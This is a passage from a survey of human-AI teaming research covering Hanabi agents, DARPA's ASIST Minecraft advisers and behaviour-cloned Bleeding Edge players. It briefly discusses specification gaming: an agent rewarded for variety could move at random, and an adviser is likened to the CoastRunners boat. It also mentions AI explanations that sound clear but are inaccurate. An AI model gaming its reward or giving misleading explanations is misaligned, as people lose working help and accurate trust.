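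Siu and colleagues conclude that several measures taken without people predict preference better than the score people achieve with the agent. The evidence is uneven. An agent's score when playing with a copy of itself predicts preference better than the human-AI score only when the random agent is included. Each measure taken without people also has just one value per agent, so without the random agent the analysis compares seven agents, however many people rated them. Three of the seven came from the same training method, so anything those three had in common could look like a cause of their popularity.

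That method is Off-Belief Learning. At its first level, an agent treats its partner's past moves as if they were random, so it takes hints almost literally. A second-level agent assumes that its partner plays like a first-level one, and so on. Conventions build up from the literal meaning of hints, which may be why people can follow them. Fukushima and colleagues found that first-level agents failed only 1.6 percentage points less often than expected from the literal meaning of the hints, compared with 21.7 points for fifth-level agents.

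People gave the Off-Belief agents some of the highest ratings, so learned agents can be popular teammates. These agents also scored higher with people than Other-Play did, even though Other-Play had the best average score with other kinds of AI agent. In this case, people's ratings agreed with the scores they achieved with the agents, but the scores between AI agents were misleading.

SmartBot and Other-Play received comparable ratings in 2025, without the clear preference seen in 2021. Experience may explain the change. Only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at least 4 on a seven-point scale, and the novices in 2021 had also distinguished little between the two agents.

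The participants could also press a button whenever a partner's move seemed questionable. In 43 percent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent had played a card, the agent already had enough information to rule out that the card would fit. This is fairly direct evidence that visible blunders annoy people. The researchers also estimate that discarding playable cards one percentage point more often lowers the rating by 9 points, but this is less certain because every agent except the random one made this mistake on about half a percent of its turns or fewer.

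### Cyclone: imitate, then complement

Kantack, at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, built an agent called Cyclone on the idea that an agent that plays like a person will probably play well with people. Cyclone scores each possible move by twelve factors that human players attend to, such as whether a card is safe to discard or whether a hint singles out a playable card. The value of a move is

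*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + … + *h*₁₂*w*₁₂,

where each *h* is usually the probability that the move brings about a certain event and each *w* is the weight attached to that event. For example, with a weight of 0.1 for a safe discard and 1 for a successful play, a certain discard is worth 0.1 and a card with a 50 percent chance of fitting is worth 0.5. Cyclone would risk playing the card.

To find human-like weights, Kantack recorded 376 of his own decisions and searched for the weights that reproduced as many as possible. The best set reproduced 64 percent of them. Johns Hopkins APL reports that these weights differed from the ones he thought he used, so even an expert's account of his own play was a poor guide to how he usually played.

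Next, Kantack searched for weights that scored well with this imitation of himself as the partner. The resulting agent put more weight on discarding, which spares the human partner from doing it. It also relied less on the convention that a singled-out card is playable, because people sometimes break that convention.

In the laboratory's 2021 contest, 21 people played with seven agents that were new to them. Cyclone won with an average of 16.5 points, about four more than an Off-Belief agent. This is good evidence for having agents practise with a model of a human player, even one copied from a single person. Kantack's comparison with human pairs drew on only two people, too few to establish that Cyclone is a better partner than a human.

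The laboratory later used Cyclone as a coach. According to Johns Hopkins APL, players improved more when Cyclone gave them advice about what to value, such as "value discards a little more", than when it told them which card to play.

### More human data, and language models

Later work had far more human games to draw on. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two agents trained with human data scored higher with strangers than experts with more than 500 hours of experience did. Experts paired with other experts still scored clearly higher, presumably because they shared more conventions.

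*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced a standard test with human proxies, which are AI agents trained to play like people. The researchers first trained the agents to imitate play from 101,096 two-player games on hanab.live. These agents often lost all their lives in unfamiliar situations, so the researchers trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from human habits. Other teams can play 1,000 games with the proxies online but cannot download them, and may train on only 1,858 of the two-player games. The table gives average scores with the two-player proxies.

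| Partner | Score |
|---|---|
| Another human proxy | 22.76 |
| Agent that practised with a clone of the full data | 22.59 |
| Off-Belief agent, no human data | 21.04 |
| Agent that practised with a clone of the public data | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described to it | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |
| Clone of the public data | 2.12 |

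Human data helped a great deal when there was enough of it. With fewer than two thousand human games, a method that used no human data did better. Fictitious co-play, which had done well with people in Overcooked, did poorly in Hanabi, though Dizdarević and colleagues trained it only once because of the cost.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models of a similar generation to DeepSeek-R1, which is now old. The models chose each move from a written description of the Hanabi game. The best averaged about 15 points, compared with more than 20 for expert humans.

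In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues took a different approach with much stronger models in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and others the rules of Hanabi and two hours to write a program that could play with strangers. Each model could test the program only with copies of itself. In one condition, it also received a written guide to the hanab.live community's basic conventions.

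The guide raised the average score of Fable's programs from 14.87 to 20.25 when they played with a hand-written bot that follows these conventions. The bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. But with the human proxies, the guide lowered Fable's average from 19.34 to 18.17, possibly because the people behind the proxies mixed and adapted their conventions, as Dizdarević and colleagues point out, instead of following the basic guide.

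The best results came from a hybrid. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by self-play and added a penalty for departing from the moves that the written program would choose:

loss = loss(self-play) + 0.2 × loss(imitation).

The hybrid based on Astra's programs scored 21.75 with the proxies and 21.97 with the bot. An Off-Belief agent scored 19.70 with the proxies but only 5.19 with the bot, so a good result with one stand-in for human players does not guarantee one with another. The study included no human players, and nobody has yet reported whether people like these agents.

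### What to optimise

There is a good case for using the team score, because Hanabi's players have agreed to pursue it and software can calculate it for millions of games. Ratings depend on who gives them, as the differences between experienced and inexperienced players showed in 2021. They may also penalise good moves that look bad. Siu and colleagues cite a move by the program AlphaGo in its Go match against Lee Sedol, which observers first thought was a mistake and later recognised as decisive. An agent trained to avoid anything that looks like a blunder would never play such a move. Siu and colleagues suggest that designers could instead warn people about surprising moves and explain them.

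The case for trust and preference is that cooperation depends on them. A player who has given up on an AI partner stops giving useful hints, and outside a game may stop using the system. Experts judged Other-Play most harshly, and they are likely to be the first users of AI teammates in operational work. A handful of games is too few to show how much lost trust would eventually lower the score.

Siu and colleagues propose rewarding agents for a mixture of performance, avoiding obvious mistakes and the statistical properties that people seem to like. That could invite specification gaming, because an agent rewarded for variety could earn that part of its reward by moving at random. Of the eight agents, the random one had the greatest variety of actions and the lowest ratings. The researchers doubt that one reward function would suit many kinds of team, since no measure strongly predicted preference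 even in a game as restricted as Hanabi.

Better questionnaires would help, because a single rating of "preference" doesn't distinguish how cooperative a partner seems during a single task from the sense of being a team, which can grow over repeated tasks. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire for each, validated with 409 people in three studies, one of which used a cooperative card game.

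Neither score nor preference is a sufficient measure of alignment in these experiments. Two agents with similar scores differed greatly in whether people felt understood, so the score leaves out something people want. But people also want to win, so a pleasant partner who loses games is not enough. Helping people feel understood and helping them win are aims that often support each other. In the human-AI games that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, people misplayed 34.4 percent of their cards with an AI that ignored intentions when it chose hints, and 14.4 percent with one that took them into account.

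The 2021 result also does not show a real conflict between the two aims, because the scores were about equal. Participants lost no points by choosing SmartBot, so the study cannot show how many they would have given up for a partner they understood. Researchers could measure this by varying the number of points players lose for choosing that partner.

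## Minecraft search and rescue: AI advisers to human teams

An AI adviser watches people do a task and sends them messages, whereas the AI system in Overcooked or Hanabi is a player that makes its own moves. The adviser can improve the result only if somebody reads a message and acts on it. People make every decision and can ignore bad advice, but they still lose time reading it. Good advice also depends on what they already know. A medic doesn't need a message about a victim she has just treated, but one about a victim she walked past could be valuable.

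DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for four years of experiments on such advisers in a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST). According to DARPA's *ASIST*, the programme aimed to build AI that could infer the goals and knowledge of human partners, predict what they would need and offer help that fits the situation. This relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and intend from what they do.

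Arizona State University and the company Aptima ran the experiments in Minecraft, which the BASALT competition also used. The pandemic influenced this choice, according to ASU News, because testing began in 2020, when participants could not come to a laboratory. Minecraft was also popular and easy to customise. The ASU Library Research Data Repository holds public data from three of the studies.

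| Study | Task | Role of the AI systems | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | Search and rescue | Predicted what players believed and would do, without advising them | 64 teams |
| Study 3 | Search and rescue | Six advisers sent messages during missions | More than 110 teams |
| Study 4 | Bomb disposal | Two advisers sent messages, and players could pick a reply from a list | 1,160 games |

### Predicting a false belief

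In a classic test of theory of mind, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket understands that Sally's belief is now false.

Study 2 of *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) included a version of this test. Teams of three had 15 minutes to find and treat victims in a damaged building. Players could leave numbered blocks to tell one another what a room contained. Two players had a key in which block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here". The third player's key reversed these two meanings.

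If the red player searches an empty room and leaves block 1 at the door, the player with the reversed key will take it as a sign of a victim and probably go in. An AI system that assumes everyone reads the blocks the same way will predict that this player stays out.

Six research teams each built an AI system and tested it on 24 missions it had not been trained on. The systems had to predict whether the player with the reversed key would enter a marked room. They also had to work out who held that key, which of three incomplete maps each player had, and what the team's final score would be. The systems nearly always did better than guessing, but human observers did better than every system on all four tests. The systems were furthest behind on the two tests that involved false beliefs.

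That gap partly reflects a difference in information. The AI systems worked from the game's log of events, while the observers mainly used video and heard the players talk. An observer who hears a player say "I thought 1 meant a victim" hardly needs to infer what the player believed. Each test also had only two or three observers, and the AI systems date from 2021, before the current generation of language models.

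### Six advisers, a human and nobody

For Study 3, the research teams turned their systems into advisers. Each human team had a medic, who could diagnose injuries, an engineer, who could clear rubble but moved slowly, and a transporter, who moved fastest and had a device for detecting victims. They had to bring each victim to the collection point for that type of injury, and two players had to stand close to a critically injured victim to stabilise them. Each team played two 17-minute missions and used the first two minutes of each for planning.

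Some teams had one of the six AI advisers, some had a human adviser, and some had none. An adviser could send a text message to one player, two players or the whole team. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) explains that the AI advisers could follow where the players went, what they did and which marker blocks they placed. The AI advisers also had survey results on the players' gaming experience, sense of direction and ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes. The human adviser watched the mission on video.

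No adviser had information about where the undiscovered victims or dangerous rooms were. An adviser with this information could have raised the score just by giving the team the locations, and the experiment could not have tested whether it understood the team.

### How one adviser chose its messages

*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) describes the adviser from the University of Southern California. The adviser estimated five qualities of the team: coordination, motivation, emotional balance, awareness of resources and readiness to help one another. It had no model of the building or the victims.

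1. The adviser made an initial estimate from the surveys. An anxious player, for example, lowered the estimate of emotional balance.
2. Programs from other research groups converted the game's log into measures of teamwork, such as whether joint tasks were advancing and whether players responded to requests.
3. The adviser used these measures to update its estimates.
4. It checked which messages suited the situation. It could report an unresponsive player, for example, only if that player had ignored at least two requests from the same teammate.
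5. It calculated how much each available message should improve the five qualities and chose accordingly.

The update follows Bayes' rule, as an example with invented numbers shows. The adviser gives a team a 50 percent chance of being well coordinated. A well-coordinated team advances a joint task in 80 percent of minutes and a badly coordinated one in 40 percent. After a minute without progress, the chance that the team is well coordinated falls to

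(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25, or 25 percent.

Pynadath and colleagues chose the links in their model, and their strengths, from background knowledge and "significant guesswork". They also had to build in the assumption that messages help, because otherwise the adviser would have calculated no benefit from sending any. The adviser's calculations therefore can't show that its advice works.

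This adviser's reward depended on the five qualities, not on the mission score. The teams it advised had the best rating for collective effort but the lowest mission scores. This resembles the boat in CoastRunners, which did well on its written objective but badly at the race. The low scores could also be because these 13 teams had generally done worse in tests of gaming skill before the missions, or because this adviser sent the fewest messages.

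Pynadath and colleagues also compared behaviour before and after each type of message. After the adviser reported an unresponsive player, unanswered requests became less frequent in 12 of 18 missions. This is weak evidence, since 18 coin tosses would produce at least 12 heads about 12 percent of the time. The adviser also sent this message when the problem was at its worst, so some improvement was likely anyway. After a reminder to help a player who had many unanswered requests, the problem became less frequent in only 2 of 20 missions.

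### Whether advice helped

Across the whole experiment, teams with a human adviser did not score significantly higher than teams with none, a result that Pynadath and colleagues call surprising. *TRIBE* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 222 missions from Study 3 and found that teams without an adviser did best. Its method, also called TRIBE, sorts missions into eight groups by what the players said to one another, then ranks the groups by average score. The table shows how many missions with each adviser fell into the higher and lower groups. The last column gives the percentage of messages followed by a move to a higher group, minus the percentage followed by a move to a lower one.

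| Adviser | Top three groups | Middle two | Bottom three | Net change after messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 7 | 5 | – |
| Charles River Analytics | 15 | 2 | 11 | −0.4 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 13 | 8 | 7 | −1.8 |
| DOLL/MIT | 12 | 6 | 10 | −1.7 |
| SIFT | 12 | 5 | 11 | −1.9 |
| University of Arizona | 11 | 7 | 10 | −1.4 |
| Human | 9 | 9 | 8 | +5.5 |
| University of Southern California | 9 | 6 | 13 | +12.5 |

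Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that the unadvised teams were stronger to begin with. This has some support, since the Southern California teams had done worse in the skill tests and the unadvised teams already talked like high-scoring teams in the opening part of the missions. But TRIBE estimates a team's quality from how its members talked during the missions, when advisers were already sending messages, so it cannot cleanly separate teams that were better from teams that talked better because no adviser interrupted them. Uneven allocation also makes the favourable figure for the Southern California adviser harder to interpret, because its teams started low and had more room to improve.

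The analysis also found that teams with any of the six AI advisers moved between groups in a significantly different pattern from unadvised teams, while teams with a human adviser did not (*p* = 0.31). The AI advisers may have disrupted how the teams normally talked. The test is fragile, though, because it spreads about 250 moves per adviser over 64 possible combinations of groups, and many moves come from the same team.

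The study was also too small to detect a moderately useful adviser, though it could have detected a very good one. The group averages in *TRIBE* imply that teams scored an average of about 560 points per mission, with a standard deviation of about 155. With 14 teams per condition, a difference between two conditions in a given mission would have to be roughly 120 points, a fifth of the average score, to be statistically significant.

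Researchers in the programme have given different accounts of the results. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* credits the advisers with improving coordination and task execution, and suggests they could be especially useful to weaker teams. Adam Fouse of Aptima told ASU News that the ability of AI to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". His assessment fits the overall comparison better.

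### Which messages went with high scores

Some kinds of advice might have helped while others did harm, even if the advisers made little difference on average. In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) sorted the messages of all six AI advisers by content and calculated how the share of each kind of message correlated with a team's score in its second mission. The table combines these results with those from their other paper on the same messages.

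| Kind of message | Example | Share of all messages | Correlation of share with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Five stabilised victims are waiting for transport | 3.2% | 0.32 |
| Mission status | Three minutes are left | 6.5% | 0.25 |
| Statement about a player's state of mind | Blue seems to need help with a critical victim | 14.5% | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Motivation | "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" | 30.2% | −0.24 |

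The advisers thus most often sent the kind of message with the worst record. In one mission, a team received "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes and "Great job adapting your behavior!" 11 times, or about one compliment or encouragement every 18 seconds. Williams and colleagues suggest that such messages may have distracted players. This seems plausible, but the correlations, which they describe as exploratory, do not show that the messages caused the difference in scores.

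The main difficulty is that an adviser's messages depend on how the mission is going. It can announce that five stabilised victims need transport only if the team has already stabilised five victims, so this message will go to successful teams whether or not it helps them. Other messages go to teams in trouble. Missions in which the Southern California adviser reported unresponsive players had an average of 46 ignored requests, compared with 26 in its other missions. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) reports that teams placed fewer marker blocks when a larger share of this adviser's messages were about using markers (*r* = −0.60). The reminders may have annoyed people, but the adviser may also have sent more of them to teams that were already neglecting their markers.

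By the same reasoning, praise should correlate positively with score, because teams that do well should earn more of it. The negative correlation for motivational messages is therefore somewhat more interesting, though many of these messages were generic and unrelated to what the team had achieved.

A further problem with shares is that sending more messages of one type lowers the shares of the others. If two of an adviser's ten messages contain information, the share of information is 20 percent. If the adviser adds 40 encouragements, the share drops to 4 percent, although the team has received the same information. The positive correlation for information and the negative one for motivation may therefore partly reflect the same thing. Counts and shares can also give different results. The number of statements about players' states of mind correlated negatively with score (*r* = −0.29),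 but their share of all messages had almost no correlation with it.

The advisers also differed in many ways besides the content of their messages, and worked with teams of different ability. Bendell and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each adviser separately. For the Charles River adviser, the share of information again correlated positively with score (0.54) and the share of motivation negatively (−0.56). However, each adviser had only about 14 teams, and Bendell and colleagues warn that their many comparisons are likely to include false positives.

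A better experiment would withhold, at random, half of the messages an adviser was about to send. Researchers could then compare what happened next in situations that differed only in whether the players had received the advice.

### The public data and what players say

All 1,160 games in the largest ASIST dataset come from Study 4. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) describes the task, in which three players have ten minutes to find and defuse bombs. Each bomb requires up to three coloured tools in the right order. A player can carry only two of the three colours, so a bomb that needs all three takes two players, and they have 15 seconds once the first tool touches it. The team can return at any time to a shop, where the clock stops while they plan and buy tools.

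The dataset is less varied than it looks from the number of games. Only 276 people took part in the 1,095 completed games, and one of them played 131 times. The participants were 20 years old on average, and 233 were male. Players' ratings of their AI adviser did not depend significantly on the team's score, but teams whose members had more gaming and social skills rated the adviser higher. As in Hanabi, such ratings are a poor substitute for measuring whether the AI system helped.

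Other researchers have used the recordings to look for early signs that a team needs help. *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and Pynadath, 2025) analysed the transcripts of the 222 missions from Study 3. Software grouped words that tend to occur together into 12 "topics". It then sorted transcripts with similar amounts of each topic into the eight groups that *TRIBE* later used.

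Average scores ranged from 635 points in the best group to 421 in the worst. Group membership explained 18.5 percent of the variation in scores, after an adjustment for the number of groups. An improved version of the method in *TRIBE* raised this to 25.4 percent. From the first tenth of a transcript, the software predicted the mission's final group with 47 percent accuracy, compared with 15.8 percent for always naming the largest group. Accuracy rose to 76 percent after three tenths of the transcript and 90 percent after half.

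These accuracies are for predicting a transcript's group, not the team's score. High accuracy halfway through a transcript is not surprising, because the first half is also half of what determines the final group. Practice may also explain part of the link between group and score. In the best group, 86 percent of the transcripts came from second missions, when teams had already played once, and an adviser would know the mission number without software. The lowest-scoring group is more informative because it contained nearly equal numbers of first and second missions, so practice apparently had not improved how these teams talked.

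In Study 4, the groups explained 44.3 percent of the variation in scores. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues attribute the better result to the unlimited planning time, which gave teams more chance to show how they work together. But the 231 missions came from only 30 teams, so the groups may partly reflect particular people or their experience.

The researchers also asked Llama 3.3, a language model from 2024, to describe the groups from Study 3. It labelled the lowest-scoring group "Good Communication", and gave fitting labels only after they showed it the ranking. They note that stronger models might do better.

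The 2025 paper proposes an adviser that would check a team's group after a tenth of the mission and again at later points, and would intervene only if the team seemed to be struggling. This could prevent 38 encouragements in one mission. But the checks only identify which teams need help, and the adviser would still have to decide what to tell them.

### Simulated teams

Experiments with human teams are slow and expensive, so some researchers hope to partly replace them with simulations. *Simulating Teams with LLM Agents* (Almutairi, Belcher and colleagues, 2025) presents VirT-Lab, a system in which language models play the members of a team. A user describes the mission and the team in ordinary language, and the simulated members move around a two-dimensional map, talk and act.

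To compare the simulation with real teams, Almutairi and colleagues recreated an ASIST rescue with a medic, an engineer, a transporter and 35 victims. They gave the simulated players average traits from the real participants and ran the mission 20 times with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The players had high trust in one another in half of the runs and low trust in the rest. Afterwards, the simulated players answered a survey adapted from the one the human players had completed.

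Human players rated their teams higher than simulated players did on all six subjects: communication, coordination, trust, leadership, confidence in the team and teamwork processes. The gap was largest for coordination and leadership and smallest for trust. Almutairi and colleagues interpret the small gap in trust as a sign that the simulation came close to how people saw their teammates. But they had set the level of trust themselves, so the result may partly reflect that setting. The comparison is also based on what players said about their teams. A language model could imitate those answers without coordinating like a human team, or coordinate like one without giving similar answers.

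Another test suggests that the simulated teams made little use of conversation. In a simpler mission with five transporters and no critically injured victims, they needed an average of 731 steps to rescue everyone, compared with 718 when they could not communicate and 1,062 when they had no memory of earlier events. Each average comes from only three runs, and five players with the same abilities can divide the building between them without much discussion. Their work is pooled on the scale of interdependence used to classify testbeds. The simulation would be a more convincing model of the ASIST teams if conversation mattered in a mission with specialised roles, as it apparently did for people.

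Twelve people also tried the software. On a five-point scale, novices rated their trust in it at 3.9 on average, while the three simulation experts rated theirs at 2.6.

### Reviewing the mission afterwards

Advice given during a mission takes people's attention away from it, so military and medical teams often discuss what happened afterward, in an after-action review. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025), from Lincoln Laboratory, adapts this practice to teams that include an AI system, to help people form an accurate idea of how their AI teammate makes decisions.

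They first built a Minecraft testbed that runs in a web browser, so participants install nothing. A person and an AI system have 15 minutes to build a house together. One version of the AI follows a decision tree, a fixed set of if-then rules, and adapts to the person's actions. It can collect materials and make tools but cannot place blocks, so the two have to cooperate. Another version uses a language model to turn the person's typed instructions into actions.

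The review tool plays synchronised videos from both players' points of view, with marks on the timeline where the AI made a decision. The user can stop at any moment and ask GPT-4 about it. If the AI kept chopping wood when the user already had enough for the whole house, the user could ask which of the AI's rules was active then and plan around it in the next round. GPT-4 answers from a written log of events and a description of how the AI makes decisions, without seeing the videos.

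Gu and colleagues propose a user trial but report no results. Participants would build three houses with the AI, with or without the review tool after each round. The researchers could also introduce random errors into what the AI perceives, decides or does, to see whether participants can identify the cause.

Such errors would make the trial much more informative than a survey of user satisfaction. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier robot study in which a language model explained the robot's logs clearly but not always accurately. A user who believes a clear but false explanation may start the next mission with more trust in the AI and a worse idea of what it will do.

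## Bleeding Edge: comparing AI players with typical human play

*Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*, a study by Sugandha Sharma and colleagues at Microsoft Research, compares the behaviour of AI players with the way people usually play the Xbox game *Bleeding Edge*. Researchers can also judge an AI player by its team's score or by what its teammates think of it.

Sharma and colleagues analysed a version of the game in which two teams of four fight over power cells, which they collect from around the map and carry to platforms to score. Each player chooses one of 13 characters. Damage characters are the strongest fighters, tanks can withstand many attacks, and support characters heal their teammates. The researchers chose this game because their jobs gave them access to its data, which covers more than 100,000 matches.

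### From button presses to a map of players

A list of button presses reveals little about a player's strategy. The researchers therefore wrote programs that detect higher-level tasks, such as attacking a healthy enemy. Each program checks when a player has the opportunity to do the task and whether the player then does it.

One such opportunity, a choice between fighting and fleeing, arises when the player is moving towards an enemy who is within 2,100 distance units and has more than half their health left. The player counts as fighting if they then deal damage, and as fleeing if they move away while the enemy is within 3,500 units. Three similar pairs of tasks cover weakened enemies and moments when the player is under attack.

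The analysis of each player has four steps:

1. The software finds every moment when both tasks in a pair were possible.
2. For each number of time steps *x* after such a moment, it calculates *P*(*x*), the number of times the player completed a task *x* steps later, divided by the number of moments when both tasks were possible. If there were 200 such moments and the player dealt damage ten steps after 20 of them, *P*(10) for fighting is 0.1.
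3. This produces one curve for fighting and one for fleeing. The researchers describe each curve by its area, the height of its peak and the time of its peak, and divide each fighting number by the matching fleeing number. That makes nine numbers per pair, or 36 for the four pairs.
4. An algorithm called UMAP turns the 36 numbers into a point on a flat map, placing players with similar numbers close together.

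The map for Daemon, a damage character, covers 637 matches by 123 people who had each played at least three matches as Daemon. Players' positions on the map did not vary with their scores, so neither style seems to be simply better play. Positions did vary with the ratio of fighting to fleeing, but this is less informative because such ratios are among the 36 numbers that determine where each point goes.

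A second map compares exploiting (moving towards the nearest power cells or platform) with exploring (moving away from them). These definitions are crude, since a player who avoids the nearest cells because enemies surround them counts as an explorer. Crude definitions may also partly explain why everyone fled more than they fought, since stepping back is easier than landing a blow.

For the third axis, the software detects when no teammate is within 3,500 units of the player and checks whether the player stays alone or rejoins the others. Sharma and colleagues picture the three axes as one space but report this one as percentages instead of a map.

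A person's position also depends on the character they are playing. Twenty-three people had played at least three matches as Daemon and at least three as ZeroCool, a support character. Of the 16 who leaned towards fleeing as Daemon, 9 (56 percent) also leaned towards fleeing as ZeroCool, as did 4 of the 7 (57 percent) who leaned towards fighting as Daemon. In this small group, knowing someone's style with one character did not help predict their style with the other.

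### The AI player

The AI player is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, with about 222 million parameters. It receives a sequence of 128 screen images and predicts what a person would do next with the controller's 12 buttons and two joysticks. The researchers trained it by behaviour cloning on 57,661 recordings, about 7,900 hours of play. They stopped training before the model had gone through all the data once, and describe it as a proof of concept.

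To compare the AI with people, the researchers started the game from random moments in recorded matches and let the AI control one player for a minute. They did this 600 times and counted each run as a separate AI player.

People varied in how much they fought, but nearly all of the AI's 116 runs as Daemon leaned strongly towards fleeing. People mostly headed for the nearest objective, though some explored more than others. The AI moved towards and away from the nearest objective about equally often, a pattern that aimless wandering would also produce. Its runs differed somewhat in this respect but did not form distinct groups of explorers and exploiters.

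The table shows how often players stayed alone. The researchers tested the AI with one character of each type.

| Character | Type | People alone | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daemon | Damage | 44.3% | 73.7% |
| Nidhoggr | Damage | 39.0% | – |
| Gizmo | Damage | 38.1% | – |
| ZeroCool | Support | 31.2% | 70.0% |
| Kulev | Support | 31.0% | – |
| Miko | Support | 32.4% | – |
| Makutu | Tank | 34.6% | 70.4% |
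| Buttercup | Tank | 38.9% | – |
| El Bastardo | Tank | 38.1% | – |

The study presents these figures as shares of playing time, but by its definitions the software counts only moments when a player has become separated from the team.

The gap between people and the AI is large, but the test put the AI at a disadvantage. The other seven players in its matches did not react. Each kept repeating the last action the recorded person had taken, so a teammate who had been walking forward kept walking. In an ordinary match, teammates come looking for one another. The unresponsive teammates may help explain why the AI fought so little, since people fought more often when teammates were nearby. Researchers could put people in matches with the same unresponsive players to find out how much this matters.

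The AI's uniformity is also partly due to comparing 123 different people with 116 runs of one model. But the similarity between its runs is probably real, because a one-minute run gives a noisier measurement than three or more full matches, and that noise should have spread the AI's points out.

### Why a model of human play differs from people

A clone can vary less than the players it imitates, even if it has learned its data well. Suppose half of all players always fight and the other half always flee. If a model cannot tell which kind of player it is imitating, its best prediction for any one encounter is a 50 percent chance of each, so it will choose at random every time. Over 100 encounters, its runs will average 50 fights, as the players do, but more than 95 percent of the runs will contain between 40 and 60, while every person has either 0 or 100. In *The Many Challenges of Human-Like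 Agents in Virtual Game Environments*, Świechowski and Ślęzak (2025) likewise expect a model trained on the general population to behave like an average player.

The AI also fled more and spent more time alone than the average human player. Small errors that build up are a likelier cause than averaging, which cannot explain a difference from the average. Suppose a clone makes ten decisions a second, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking it into a situation that no recorded player faced. The chance that this happens at least once in a minute is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45 percent. After that, further errors become more likely.

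In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested an agent trained to imitate recorded human play in *Bleeding Edge*. The agent had to cross a small island to one of three "jumppads", which launch players onto the main part of the map. A good player needs about ten seconds, but the agent reached a jumppad in only 56 percent of attempts. The researchers think this was probably because the test differed from the recordings. For example, the agent began without any preceding images. Further training on 300 successful human runs raised the success rate to 89 percent.

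A model can also predict the next action accurately and still play badly. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) trained models on more than 8,300 hours of human play in 3D games. Early versions had good training results but played poorly in live games, partly because the software resized images in two slightly different ways. People could not see the difference, but it changed the models' choices.

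Another problem is that people often hold the same button for many frames, so a model that receives earlier actions can predict the next one by copying the last, while making little use of what is on the screen. Yue and colleagues found that larger models trained on more data generally relied more on the screen. The AI in the Sharma study received only images, so it had no earlier actions to copy.

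Prediction accuracy gives little weight to rare but decisive actions. In one maze, a player must press three red buttons to open a door, and Yue and colleagues' models often failed to press them all. Pressing a button takes only a moment, so missing one barely lowers accuracy, even though it keeps the door shut. The models succeeded much more often when given the written instruction "press the red button".

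Even comparing how often people and a clone do something can be misleading. In Hanabi, *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* found that a clone of human players had learned to play cards it had received no hint about, as people sometimes do, but it did so in different situations.

### Other measures of human-likeness

In several other studies, people judge how human-like the AI players are. *Learning to Move Like Professional Counter-Strike Players* (2024) describes a small transformer trained to imitate how experienced players move in the commercial shooter *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. When human evaluators compared it with commercial bots and with bots that follow hand-written movement rules, its TrueSkill rating for human-likeness was 16 to 59 percent higher than theirs. The study's own metrics correlated with these judgements. The model also had to run on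 the little computing power that a commercial game can spare for its bots. Justesen, Kaselimi and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Bots for Tactical Shooters Using Compute-Efficient Sensors*, also name computing limits as an obstacle to using game-playing AI in commercial games.

A program can also judge whether a player is human. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a neural network to tell people from bots in logs of the commercial top-down 2D game *Tactical Troops: Anthracite Shift*. It recognised 81 percent of the human players, and 87 percent of the players it labelled human were human. Such a classifier can detect that bots differ from people without showing how. The axes of the *Bleeding Edge* study are cruder, but they give a designer some idea of what to change.

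A reinforcement learning agent can look more human than one trained only to copy human play. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025), judges watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like player. People won 74 percent of their comparisons, the best reinforcement learning agent won 71 percent, and a plain behaviour clone won 43 percent. The study did not use a commercial game.

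Because human-likeness is hard to define, some researchers look for behaviour that is clearly not human. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives rapid camera shaking and spinning on the spot as examples, since a person would find them disorienting. Yue and colleagues had raters count such faults along with missed targets and idle time, so their count mixes human-likeness with skill. Świechowski and Ślęzak point out that people often do things with no purpose in the game, such as drawing shapes on the ground with a character that leaves a trail of ice. A rater looking for good play might mark that down.

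People who play against an AI can also notice whether it responds to them. In *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (2026), 9 of 15 participants said the most human-like of three agent types was the one that combined a language model with reinforcement learning. Some said these agents seemed to adapt to the way participants played. But no type had an average human-likeness rating above neutral. The *Bleeding Edge* test gave the AI little chance to show such adaptation, because nobody else in the match was responding to events.

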